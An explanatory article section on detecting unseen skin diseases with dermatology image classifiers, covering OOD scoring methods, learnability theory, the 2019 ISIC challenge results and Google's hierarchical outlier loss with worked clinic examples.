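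The alternative is to add a single "reject" class and train the network to put all the outliers in it. The probability of this class is the OOD score. Suppose the four-class network gains this class and gives the Merkel cell carcinoma a raw score of 2 for it. The probability of "reject" is then 94.8%, and the case goes to a person. If the tumour looks nothing like the training outliers and gets a raw score of −4 instead, the probability of "reject" is 4.3% and that of "vascular lesion" is still 87%.

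Yucen Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with everyday photographs. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the reject class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Guha Roy and colleagues point out that a single reject class is also hard to learn when its members have little in common, so they give each rare condition among the training outliers its own class.

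Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on the classes it was trained to recognize. In another test by Yucen Li's team, it improved detection of most kinds of new object but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known ones. A skin classifier with the same problem might become less accurate when a clinic changes its camera.

Every method relies on an assumption about the diseases still to come:

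| Method | A new disease must… |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | leave the classifier undecided between known diseases |
| Energy | produce low raw scores for all known diseases |
| Mahalanobis distance | have features far from every class average |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | have features far from every training image |
| Isolation forest | have extreme values on some features |
| Likelihood | look rare under a model of the known images |
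| Outlier exposure | resemble the training outliers enough to lower confidence |
| Reject class | resemble the training outliers more than the known diseases |

### Setting the threshold without the disease

A developer can set a threshold using only known diseases. For example, they can keep 1,000 lesions with these diseases out of training, compute their OOD scores, and place the threshold just above the 950th-lowest score. If future patients with known diseases resemble this group, the software will send about 5% of them to a person unnecessarily.

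Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) also use only known images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*. For each unit inside the network, they count how many training images activate it at least as strongly as the new image does. If 9 out of 999 do, the *p*-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1%. Their detector then searches for the group of units whose *p*-values are the most unusual when taken together.

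Developers can use images of known conditions to set a detector's false-alarm rate, but not to estimate what share of patients with an unseen disease it will catch. At the same threshold, the detector could catch 90% of the cases of one new disease and 4% of another. It could even miss every case of a new disease, because any detector that accepts most known lesions must accept some range of appearances, and the new disease could fall entirely within that range.

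The total number of flagged images doesn't settle the matter either. If unseen diseases make up a share π of all cases and the detector catches a share *r* of them, the share of all images flagged is

(1 − π) × 5% + π × *r*

The detector flags 5.3% of images both when π = 1% and *r* = 35% and when π = 0.4% and *r* = 80%. Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, note that the share of new diseases can vary greatly between clinics and is very hard to estimate. A hospital could estimate π and *r* by having dermatologists review a random sample of the accepted images, but the estimates would describe the diseases that patients had during the audit and might not hold for the next disease, which could look different.

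Researchers often use the "unseen" disease to set thresholds. Mohseni and colleagues left actinic keratosis out of the training data but included 428 images of it in the validation set, which they used to choose a threshold for each of the seven known diagnoses. They adjusted the thresholds one at a time to get the highest average accuracy across all eight conditions, including actinic keratosis. Their test measures how well the detector works after tuning on hundreds of images of the disease, which a developer would not have for a truly new one. Guha Roy and colleagues ran a stricter test by using different rare conditions for training, tuning and testing.

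Mohseni and colleagues had good reason to use separate thresholds, because classifiers tend to be less confident about diagnoses with few training images. With one threshold for all diagnoses, most false alarms come from these rarer ones. An overall false alarm rate of 5% among known lesions could therefore mean 2% for ordinary moles and a much higher rate for SCC.

Papers often summarise detectors by the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR), but the meaning of this figure depends on which images count as positive. If the positives are images of unseen diseases, the FPR is the share of images of known diseases that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the positives. Setting the threshold for this requires examples of the unseen diseases. Many papers instead count images of known diseases as positive, so the FPR is the share of unfamiliar images that the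 detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones.

### When detection is learnable

More training data usually makes a classifier better at diagnosing known diseases, and learning theory can describe how quickly it improves. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same holds for detecting unknown diseases. They call the task learnable if, as the known data grow, some algorithm trained only on those data gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error possible with its set of rules. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unseen data in a given collection.

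Detecting unfamiliar images is provably not learnable if the collection includes every possible combination of known and unfamiliar images. The difficulty comes from images that could belong to either group. Suppose 10% of known lesions have an ambiguous appearance, and every case of an unseen tumour has it too. A detector that accepts the ambiguous images will miss every case of the tumour, while one that flags them will also flag 10% of known lesions.

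| Share of cases with the unseen tumour | Error if the detector accepts them | Error if the detector flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

Flagging the image is better than accepting it only when the tumour is common enough. The training data contain only known lesions, so they are the same however common the tumour is, and no algorithm can find the better choice from them. Weighting a missed cancer more heavily would change the point at which flagging becomes better, but the developer would still need to know how common the tumour is.

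Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if no image could belong to both the known and the unfamiliar group. The proof covers sets of rules with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), which generally includes neural networks of a fixed size. The training data don't show whether the gap between any two images should be filled by more known lesions or by a new disease. Fang and colleagues also prove similar results for the AUROC, so the problem does not come only from having to choose a threshold.

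They also find cases where detection is learnable. If the known data can come from only a limited number of distributions, the task is learnable exactly when a single rule can be close to the best for both the known images and every possible set of unseen ones. This is plausible for far-OOD images, which differ clearly in content and style, but much less so for rare cancers that resemble harmless lesions. The authors conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

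Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a somewhat more hopeful result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They use a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed may differ from case to case without an upper limit. Detection is still not always learnable when the known and unseen images don't overlap, but it becomes learnable if the two groups are always more than some fixed distance τ apart. The detector can then use the nearest-neighbour score with τ as the threshold, accepting every image within τ of a training image and flagging the rest.

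Nobody can supply a τ that is valid for every future skin disease, because two diseases can look almost the same in a photograph, making the distance between them close to zero. But these theorems concern the worst case, and a detector may still catch many of the new diseases that actually occur. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data are easier to handle than the cases the theory must cover.

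### What training can discard

Suppose a classifier has to separate blood vessel marks, which are red, from moles, which are brown, and all the lesions in the training data are smooth. Colour is enough to tell them apart, so training does little to make the network represent surface texture. The network may then compute exactly the same features for a red tumour with a broken surface as for a vessel mark. Any out-of-distribution score that depends only on these features or on the classifier's raw outputs, including energy and the Mahalanobis distance, will be the same for both images, so no threshold can separate them.

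Yucen Li and colleagues got a similar result with cats and dogs. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Training on a single kind of image can make this worse. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that the averages of *K* classes differ along at most *K* − 1 directions in the space of features. Training preserves those directions and tends to shrink the others. In six of the eight image collections they tested, such as satellite photographs and stained tissue, the network had 2,048 features but effectively used only about as many directions as there were classes. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions,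 a network trained on one kind of image discards all information about which kind an image belongs to.

The effect may be weaker for skin lesions, which vary a lot within a diagnosis. The network kept many more directions for Yang and colleagues' other two collections, rocks and waste, which also vary a lot within each class. However, none of the eight collections consists of skin photographs.

A network trained on a wide variety of images solves only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it wrongly accepted 1.09% of images of a different kind, but 81.21% of images from unseen classes of the same kind. Such a network could reliably reject a photograph of a sheet of paper and still accept most cases of an unseen skin disease.

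Sometimes the network keeps the information that separates unfamiliar inputs from known ones, but the detector cannot find it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, compared detectors with a simple classifier that had labelled examples of the unfamiliar classes. The classifier separated these from the known classes with an AUROC of 87% to 100% across 19 tests on text, documents and everyday images, and none of the detectors without the labels matched it. Yucen Li's team raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the features. However, they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse for others.

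### The "wrong questions" critique

Yucen Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. Distance scores measure whether an image has unusual features, and softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the diagnosis. Neither measures whether the image shows something outside the training classes. A typical mole photographed next to a scar may have unusual features, and a lesion that looks halfway between two known diseases may leave the classifier uncertain, but both are known conditions. If a tumour outside the training classes closely resembles a vessel mark, its features may look ordinary and the classifier may be confident.

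The experiments behind this argument mostly use ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Some ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's confidence is often low. Softmax-type scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, such scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) later found that every conventional classifier it tested accepted most unfamiliar images at that threshold, even with the best of 21 detectors.

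One popular approach trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar image. According to the critique, the networks agree more as the training data grow, even if unseen diseases are as common as before. Larger models improve detection, but slowly. For the largest network the critique tested, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. Better diagnosis does not guarantee better detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 networks of the same type, each trained differently, and found that detection improved with accuracy up to a point and then declined slightly.

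The replies to the critique are mostly indirect. Balachandran's work supports the critique's main claim but also shows that some poor results come from faulty tests. In one benchmark, the supposedly unfamiliar class was part of the training data, so the detector correctly scored it as familiar and got an AUROC of 32.6%. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. Krumpl and colleagues found large differences between detectors. Those based on distances or statistics of the network's features were less sensitive to how the network was trained than those based on its output. A developer can therefore benefit from choosing and testing a detector carefully.

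A second reply is that a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. Yucen Li's team accept that current methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. If unseen skin diseases often have unusual features, a distance score will send to a doctor some patients who would otherwise have been discharged. The critique therefore gives little reason not to use a detector as an extra check, even though it is a strong argument against promising that the detector will catch the next unseen disease.

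The direct solution is to estimate the probability that an image comes from outside the known classes, which requires some description of what is outside. A likelihood ratio uses a second model for this, and a reject class uses a set of examples. Yucen Li's team consider the reject class the most natural fix if the examples are representative. Dermatology developers can partly meet that condition by collecting photographs of known rare diseases, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, but they cannot do this for a disease that nobody expects, such as mpox in Europe and the Americas before 2022.

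## What classifiers do with withheld diseases: the 2019 ISIC challenge

A reject class works only if its training examples resemble the new diseases that appear later. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which keeps a large public archive of dermoscopic images, ran a competition that tested this. ISIC (2019) told the teams that their systems would have to identify a test category missing from the training data. The teams did not know which conditions it would contain.

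Teams received 25,331 labelled training images in eight classes: melanoma, BCC, SCC (including Bowen's disease), actinic keratosis, ordinary moles, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. This list is close to DERM's. The test set had 8,238 images, 6,191 from the eight classes and 2,047 from outside them. Most of the test images came from hospitals in Barcelona and Vienna, and pathologists had confirmed every cancer. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results of 129 image-only algorithms submitted by 64 teams.

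### What was missing, and how much it counted

*BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) describes the Barcelona images, which include 2,040 of the 2,047 unseen images. The largest group is 632 images of non-primary melanoma, which usually means melanoma that has spread to the skin from a tumour elsewhere. The rest show 422 benign growths, 395 scars, 375 inflammatory conditions such as eczema and psoriasis, 116 normal variations in skin colour, 68 infections and 32 others. Many of these conditions are common, and the algorithms had no class for them only because the organisers put all the images of them in the test set. None of the named groups consists of rare primary cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma.

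ISIC ranked the entries by balanced accuracy, which is the share of images labelled correctly in each of the nine categories, averaged across the categories. The unseen conditions made up a quarter of the test images but counted for a ninth of the score, the same weight as the 91 images of dermatofibroma. An algorithm that labelled every image from the eight known classes correctly but never used the label "none of the others" would have scored 88.9%.

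The formula also gave teams that wanted to win good reason to concentrate on the known diseases. Suppose a team adds a detector for withheld diseases that wrongly rejects some known lesions, lowering the share of correct answers in each known class by 5 percentage points. Because the eight known classes make up eight ninths of the score, the detector must catch 40% of the images of withheld diseases to make up the loss. In a clinic, where a missed cancer does far more harm than a review, the same detector might be worth having even if it caught far fewer.

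### Dermatologists and algorithms on the same images

Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists, each with at least two years of daily dermoscopy, to sort test images online into the same nine categories, including the one for conditions outside the training data. The dermatologists first practised on three sets of 30 training images, then classified test images 30 at a time. They gave 2,460 ratings of 1,269 test images. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the nine categories.

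| Condition | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| BCC | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| SCC | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Ordinary mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Unseen conditions | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The best algorithm averaged 19.0 correct answers per set of 30, compared with 15.7 for the dermatologists, but its overall score does not show that it failed on the conditions missing from its training data. The top three algorithms did worse on these conditions than the average algorithm, which is consistent with the incentives in the scoring.

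The dermatologists' score of 26% was not high either. They put about three in four unseen lesions into one of the eight known classes, even though a correct answer required only choosing "none of the others", not naming the disease. They worked from a single image and could not talk to or examine the patient, which would often settle whether a mark is a scar. Still, their advantage was probably not just a greater willingness to choose "none of the others", because they also had a higher AUROC for separating unseen conditions from known ones.

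The algorithms are seven years old, but newer systems have not clearly overtaken experts on unusual cases. EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts* reports a 2026 comparison of three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, including rare and atypical ones. The systems could outperform less experienced clinicians but did not match the expert dermatologists. That result combines common and rare cases, so it does not isolate the effect of a disease missing from the training data.

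On the full test set, the top 25 algorithms correctly labeled an average of 11% of the images of conditions missing from their training data as "none of the others". They gave that label almost as often to SCCs (8%), a cancer they had trained on, and to 2% of the ordinary moles.

### Which way the errors went

The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the unseen images as cancer (32.4% as BCC, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as SCC). They labelled another 15% as actinic keratosis and gave about 27% one of the four harmless labels. Combalia and colleagues conclude that using such software to decide on biopsies would lead to many unnecessary ones. They suggest that colour explains the frequent BCC labels, since BCCs are often pink and so were most of the unseen lesions.

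The errors differed greatly between conditions. The table combines Hernández-Pérez and colleagues' image counts with the average answers of the top 25 algorithms.

| Unseen condition | Images | Labelled cancer | Labelled actinic keratosis | Labelled harmless | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 395 | 57% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Normal variations | 116 | 53% | 7% | 28% | 12% |
| Inflammatory conditions | 375 | 48% | 19% | 23% | 10% |
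| Benign growths | 422 | 39% | 13% | 36% | 11% |
| Infections | 68 | 30% | 7% | 49% | 14% |
| Non-primary melanoma | 632 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The last row matters most for missed cancers, but Combalia and colleagues give no result for it; their breakdown covers only five benign groups. The headline figure of 47.1% also seems to exclude the non-primary melanomas. Averaging the five benign groups, weighted by image count, gives 47% for cancer as a whole and almost exactly the published shares for melanoma, BCC and SCC. If the total included the 632 melanoma images, the algorithms would have had to give them nearly the same mix of labels as scars and eczema, which is unlikely.

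The official scoring may also have left out these 632 images. The winning team reports that its algorithm recognised 0.283% of the unseen category. That matches 4 images out of 1,415, the number left after subtracting 632 from 2,047. No whole number of images out of 2,047 gives the same percentage.

The challenge is therefore good evidence that classifiers raise false alarms on unseen harmless conditions, but it does not show how often they label unseen cancers harmless. The 27% labelled harmless cannot serve as an estimate because those lesions really were benign. The wrong label would not have hidden a cancer, although a patient with eczema or an infection might have gone without treatment. The share also ranged from 14% for scars to 49% for infections, so it depends heavily on what the unseen condition looks like.

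The top 25 algorithms correctly identified only 46% of melanomas without pigment, compared with 71% of pigmented melanomas. But they labelled fewer of the unpigmented melanomas harmless (11%, compared with 20%) because they mistook many of them for BCC, which would still lead to a referral in triage. A pink Merkel cell carcinoma might also be mistaken for BCC and referred, but testing this would require images of that cancer.

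### How the winning team handled the unknown category

Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) describe the winning entry in *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*. It averaged the predictions of many networks. They added a ninth, "reject" class and trained it on 353 images from a web search, of healthy skin, warts, cysts, angiomas and other benign changes.

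The mixture was a poor match for the test. The image types the team lists do not include scars, eczema or non-primary melanoma, which together made up most of the unseen images. The mixture did include angiomas, which are growths of blood vessels. The challenge already counted these as vascular lesions, so the networks were trained on similar lesions under two labels. The team had no labelled examples of the real category and so could not check the ninth class before submitting. In a test with one of the smaller networks, average sensitivity on the known classes fell from 66.7% to 65.8% when the ninth class was added, well within the variation between runs.

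The winning entry had a balanced accuracy of 63.6%, but it almost never used the ninth class correctly. Combalia and colleagues put its success on unseen images at 1.6%. Gessert and colleagues put it at 0.3%, but they calculated this figure differently from the ranking score.

The ninth class's probability tended to be higher for unseen conditions than for known ones, with an AUROC of 77.5%, but it rarely exceeded the probabilities of all eight known diagnoses. Rejecting images above a separate, lower threshold, as purpose-built detectors do, would have caught more unseen lesions but also rejected more known ones.

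A second version of the entry also used the patient's age, sex and the position of the lesion on the body. The AUROC for unseen conditions fell to 61.2%, and the algorithm recognised none of them. Gessert and colleagues think the web images were responsible, because they came without patient details. The networks could learn to associate missing details with the "ninth class", which did not help with test images that included those details. The team had tried to prevent this by randomly deleting details from other training images, but this did not work well enough. Any developer who collects images of rare diseases from a different source than the common ones risks the same problem.

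Other teams used a separate yes-or-no probability for each known class, or rejected images when the probabilities were spread evenly across the classes. ISIC's ranking lists at least seven entries whose titles mention outliers, anomalies or a similar idea, and they finished between third and 46th. The results suggest that the classifiers were often confident about unfamiliar lesions.

### Testing without the unseen images

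Researchers still use the challenge's images to develop classifiers, but several papers from 2026 leave out the unseen conditions. Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, report removing all 2,047 images of these conditions from the official test set because their system has only eight classes. Their comparison table includes another recent system tested on the same 6,191 remaining images.

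The new system has a balanced accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 63.6% for the 2019 winner, though its developers warn that the tests differ. That difference in tests is large enough to reverse the ranking. The winner's score is an average over nine categories, one of which, the unseen category, contributed almost nothing. Its average over the other eight is about 71%. If the new system were tested on all nine and got every unseen image wrong, its score would fall to about 58%.

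The choice of test images has just as large an effect on ordinary accuracy, the share of all images labelled correctly:

| Test of Alptekin and colleagues' system | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the challenge's training images, held back | About 5,070 | 93.2% |
| Official test set without the unseen conditions | 6,191 | 74.9% |
| Official test set with each unseen image counted as an error | 8,238 | 56.3% |

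The last row is calculated from the row above it and assumes that the system always gives one of its eight diagnoses, so a system that could abstain might score higher. The first drop, of about 18 points, was not caused by unseen diseases. One likely reason for it is that Alptekin and colleagues divided the training collection by image, so photographs of the same lesion could be in both the training and test parts. They explain that they could not divide it by lesion because some images had no lesion identifier.

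Other papers do not use the official test set. *Design of a feature-optimized hybrid CNN–Transformer model for melanoma-vs.-non-melanoma classification* (2026) divides the 25,331 training images into parts for training, tuning and testing. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* (2026) also tests on a fifth of them. *GSARC* (2026) does the same and describes this as a test on an "independent dataset". However, the challenge's training images include HAM10000, the collection used to develop its method, so the two are not fully independent. Like Khan and Ahmad's study of deferral, all three papers therefore test only on known conditions.

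Leaving out images of the withheld diseases is reasonable for a narrow question, such as whether a new network separates melanomas from moles better than an old one. It becomes misleading when a paper then recommends the system for triage, because a clinic cannot exclude patients whose conditions were missing from the training data.

An average over all test images does not show how well a classifier handles the withheld diseases. In *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, Ma, Han and Liu (2026) tested on all 8,238 images and rejected any whose highest probability was below 60%. They report 70.2% accuracy but no separate figure for the unseen conditions, so readers cannot tell how many images of those conditions the rule caught. Their "macro balanced accuracy" of 75.4% also differs from the challenge's measure because it averages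 sensitivity and specificity within each class. An algorithm that rejects nothing scores 50% for the unknown category on their measure and zero on the challenge's. Ma and colleagues then tested an improved version only on images from the eight known classes.

### A new clinic with a familiar disease

The challenge also shows how much accuracy can vary between collections when the diseases are the same. Without the unseen conditions, the median algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 68% on the Vienna images and 49% on the Barcelona images. Including those conditions lowered the Barcelona figure to 42%. Both hospitals had supplied training images, but the Barcelona collection has more difficult ones, such as lesions on nails and lesions too large for the lens.

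Algorithms can also learn to associate a source with a diagnosis. In one subset of the Vienna images, the top 25 algorithms recognised 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues attribute such differences to how common each diagnosis was in each source. If nearly all the training images with a certain look are moles, a network can do well in training by classifying every such image as a mole.

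Ternov, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnostics*, tested how networks trained on the same 25,331 images perform at new clinics, using AISC-2021, a Danish collection of 26,591 dermoscopic images. The networks were significantly less accurate on the Danish moles, melanomas and actinic keratoses than on the ISIC ones. When the task was to diagnose melanoma, they misclassified 31.1% of the melanomas, and thick tumours were no less likely to be misclassified than thin ones.

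These errors are missed cases of melanoma, which was one of the eight training classes, with 4,522 images. The change of source cannot explain all of them, because the top 25 algorithms also mislabeled 30% of melanomas in the challenge itself. That task had nine possible answers, and the figures are not directly comparable.

Ternov and colleagues also simulated triage, in which the networks only had to mark lesions as suspicious or not. Sensitivity rose to 99.7%, but the networks marked 92.7% of all lesions as suspicious and cleared only 8.2% of the harmless ones. Such a cautious threshold would probably also catch many cancers missing from the training data, because it clears so few lesions of any kind. But it would leave dermatologists with nearly all the work the software was meant to take over.

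## How well detectors find withheld diseases in experiments

The 2019 challenge gave teams no examples of the unseen conditions and little reason to work on them. Guha Roy and colleagues at Google designed both a classifier and a test for such conditions. They included some rare skin diseases in the classifier's training data, then tested whether it flagged other rare diseases as unfamiliar.

### A test with different rare diseases at each stage

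The cases came from the American teledermatology records described earlier, with their 26 common and 199 rare conditions. The researchers divided the rare conditions into three groups and used each group at one stage only. Guha Roy and Ren give the numbers:

| Stage | Common conditions | Cases | Rare conditions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Tuning | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
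| Final test | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

The same 26 common conditions appear at all three stages, but each rare condition appears at only one. To do well in the final test, a network therefore has to identify diseases absent from its training as outside the common 26, and cannot rely on having memorised the rare diseases it was trained on.

This is a near-OOD test. Every case shows a skin disease and comes from the same practice, so differences in camera or clinic give the detector little help. That makes the test harder than many later ones and closer to the problem of a missing diagnosis, but the results don't show how well the detector would work at a different practice.

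Rare conditions make up 44% of the final test, twice their share of the full records. This share affects how many patients the software sends to a person, though not the AUROC. Any estimate of that number for a clinic has to use the clinic's own mix of patients.

### The hierarchical outlier loss

A single reject class is hard to learn, so the hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss gives each of the 68 rare training diseases its own output. The 26 common conditions also have one output each, for a total of 94.

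The training loss has two parts:

loss = *L*<sub>fine</sub> + λ × *L*<sub>coarse</sub>

For each training case, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The network assigns a probability to each of the 94 conditions. The probabilities add up to one.
2. The fine loss is −log of the probability assigned to the true condition. It is small when the network names the right disease with confidence.
3. The probabilities of the 26 common conditions add up to the probability of "common", and those of the 68 rare ones add up to the probability of "rare".
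4. The coarse loss is −log of the probability assigned to the correct group.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of the two losses. The weight λ sets how much the coarse one counts.

An invented example shows what the coarse loss adds. Suppose a training case has one of the rare diseases and λ is 1. Two networks give the true disease the same low probability but spread the remaining probability differently.

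| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| The true rare disease | 10% | 10% |
| The other 67 rare diseases | 50% | 10% |
| The 26 common conditions | 40% | 80% |
| Fine loss | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Coarse loss | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Total loss | 2.81 | 3.91 |

The fine loss is equally high for both networks, but the coarse loss is lower for network A because that network classed the case as probably rare.

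The OOD score is the sum of the probabilities the network assigns to all 68 rare diseases, so a new disease can score high without closely resembling any one of them. Suppose the network assigns 30% to eczema, 10% to other common conditions and 15% to each of four rare diseases that the new disease partly resembles. Eczema is the most probable single diagnosis, but the OOD score is 60%, which may be high enough to send the case to a person.

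A developer could also split the task in two, first deciding whether a case is common or rare and then identifying the disease. Guha Roy and Ren report that this worked less well than doing both at once, possibly because the first decision became a bottleneck for the second.

### What the loss and the ensemble gained

Guha Roy and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones on the withheld diseases:

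| Method | AUROC for unseen conditions |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.1% |
| Single reject class | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical outlier loss | 79.4% |
| Mixed ensemble | 83.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance and the softmax score need no examples of rare diseases. Training on such examples as a single reject class raised the AUROC by 3.5 percentage points over the softmax score. Giving each rare disease its own class and using the coarse loss raised it by another 3.8 points.

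The gain did not depend on one lucky starting point. Before training on skin cases, a network normally learns general visual features from another collection of images, a step called pretraining. Guha Roy and Ren report results for four kinds:

| Pretraining | Reject class | Hierarchical loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (labelled everyday photographs) | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| BiT-L (a much larger labelled collection) | 75.6% | 79.4% |
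| SimCLR (matching altered copies of one image, without labels) | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| MICLe (also matching different photographs of one patient) | 76.7% | 78.8% |

The hierarchical loss improved every version by 2.0 to 3.8 points, and its worst result was slightly better than the reject class's best. But the choice of pretraining made about as much difference as the loss.

The mixed ensemble combines networks with different pretraining, some using the hierarchical loss and some the reject class. It was better than an ensemble of identically built networks at detecting unseen conditions and at diagnosing common ones. One likely reason is that networks trained differently make different mistakes, so one may flag an unfamiliar tumour that another misses.

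Detection also improved when Guha Roy and colleagues trained with more outliers. This is the study's most useful finding for developers, because photographs of some rare diseases helped the network flag *other* rare diseases. A few cases of a disease may therefore be worth collecting even if they are too few to teach the network to diagnose it reliably. But the final test covered only 65 conditions, so a different set of rare diseases could give a noticeably different AUROC.

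### A clinic of 1,000 patients

The ensemble had an AUROC of 83.0%, but its FPR was 61.4% at a TPR of 95%. What these rates mean for patients depends on which group counts as positive, which Guha Roy and colleagues do not state outright. Their score is higher for unfamiliar cases and they describe the AUROC as performance for outliers, so the more natural reading is that the unseen conditions are the positives. On that reading, a threshold that flags 95% of cases with unseen conditions also flags 61.4% of cases with familiar ones. Under the opposite convention, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar cases would miss 61.4% of unseen ones.

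Among 1,000 patients, 200 would have unseen conditions if the share were close to that in the American records. If unseen conditions are the positives, the threshold catches 190 of those 200 patients (95%) and wrongly flags about 491 of the 800 with known conditions (61.4%). If known conditions are the positives, the software accepts 760 of the 800 patients with known conditions (95%) and wrongly accepts about 123 of the 200 with unseen ones (61.4%).

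| | Unseen conditions are positive | Known conditions are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases sent to a person | 491 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Unseen cases sent to a person | 190 of 200 | 77 of 200 |
| All cases sent to a person | 681 | 117 |
| Unseen cases let through | 10 | 123 |
| Cases the software answers | 319 | 883 |
| Share of its answers given to unseen cases | 3.1% | 13.9% |

On the first reading, the detector is thorough but saves little work, because dermatologists would still look at more than two thirds of the patients, leaving only 319 to the software. On the second reading, it saves much more work but misses most cases of the withheld diseases.

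The detector does much better than chance in both cases. If the clinic chose 681 patients at random to send to a dermatologist, the software would answer about 64 patients with unseen conditions, compared with 10 with the detector. If the clinic chose 117 at random, the software would answer about 177 patients with unseen conditions, compared with 123 with the detector.

The clinic needs more reviews to find each unseen case as unseen conditions become rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients have one, then on the first reading the detector catches 19 of them but also flags 602 of the 980 patients with known conditions. The clinic would carry out 621 reviews, almost as many as before, to find a tenth as many unseen cases. A cancer pathway with a narrower mix of patients than general dermatology could easily be in this position, although its detector would face different diseases and might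 perform better or worse.

The 95% threshold is a research convention, and a clinic could choose one that sends fewer cases for review but misses more unseen conditions. The trade-off is unavoidable because, at an AUROC of 83%, the scores of known and unseen cases overlap heavily.

### The clinical cost matrix

To compare whole systems, the Google team gave each kind of error a penalty. The version in Guha Roy and Ren is:

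| | Software gives a diagnosis | Software abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Known condition | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Unseen condition | 1 | 0 |

The hierarchical method had a lower estimated cost than the reject class at every operating point tested. This matters more than the AUROC alone because the cost includes wrong diagnoses of common conditions. A detector that found more unseen diseases by misdiagnosing more common conditions would not do better on this measure.

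If unseen conditions are the positives, the 491 needless abstentions among the 1,000 patients add 245.5 in penalties and the ten unseen cases let through add 10, for a total of 255.5. Answering every case adds 200 for the unseen conditions alone. The detector therefore lowers the total penalty only if at least 56 of the 491 needless abstentions, about 11%, replace a wrong diagnosis. That is quite possible, since difficult known cases often look unfamiliar too, but a detector that catches 95% of unseen cases can still do worse under these penalties than answering every case.

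The penalties represent lost trust among the doctors who use the software, and Guha Roy and Ren describe them as simplifications. They are a weak guide to discharging patients. For a case with an 80% chance of being one common condition and a 20% chance of being an unseen one, the expected penalty is 0.2 for giving the common diagnosis and 0.4 for abstaining, so the software should answer. The earlier discharge example had almost the same odds but favoured a review, because it treated one missed cancer as equal to 200 reviews.

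Guha Roy and colleagues also analysed detection separately by how dangerous the conditions were, and reported gains over simpler methods. An overall AUROC, like overall sensitivity, can hide poor detection of the most dangerous conditions. In a hypothetical test where a tenth of the unseen cases are dangerous, an AUROC of 65% for those and 85% for the rest would average 83%, which would look the same as the ensemble's overall figure.

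### Later detectors on skin images

Papers since 2021 report results on skin images that range from near-chance to perfect detection. Most of the variation comes from what the researchers chose to treat as unfamiliar.

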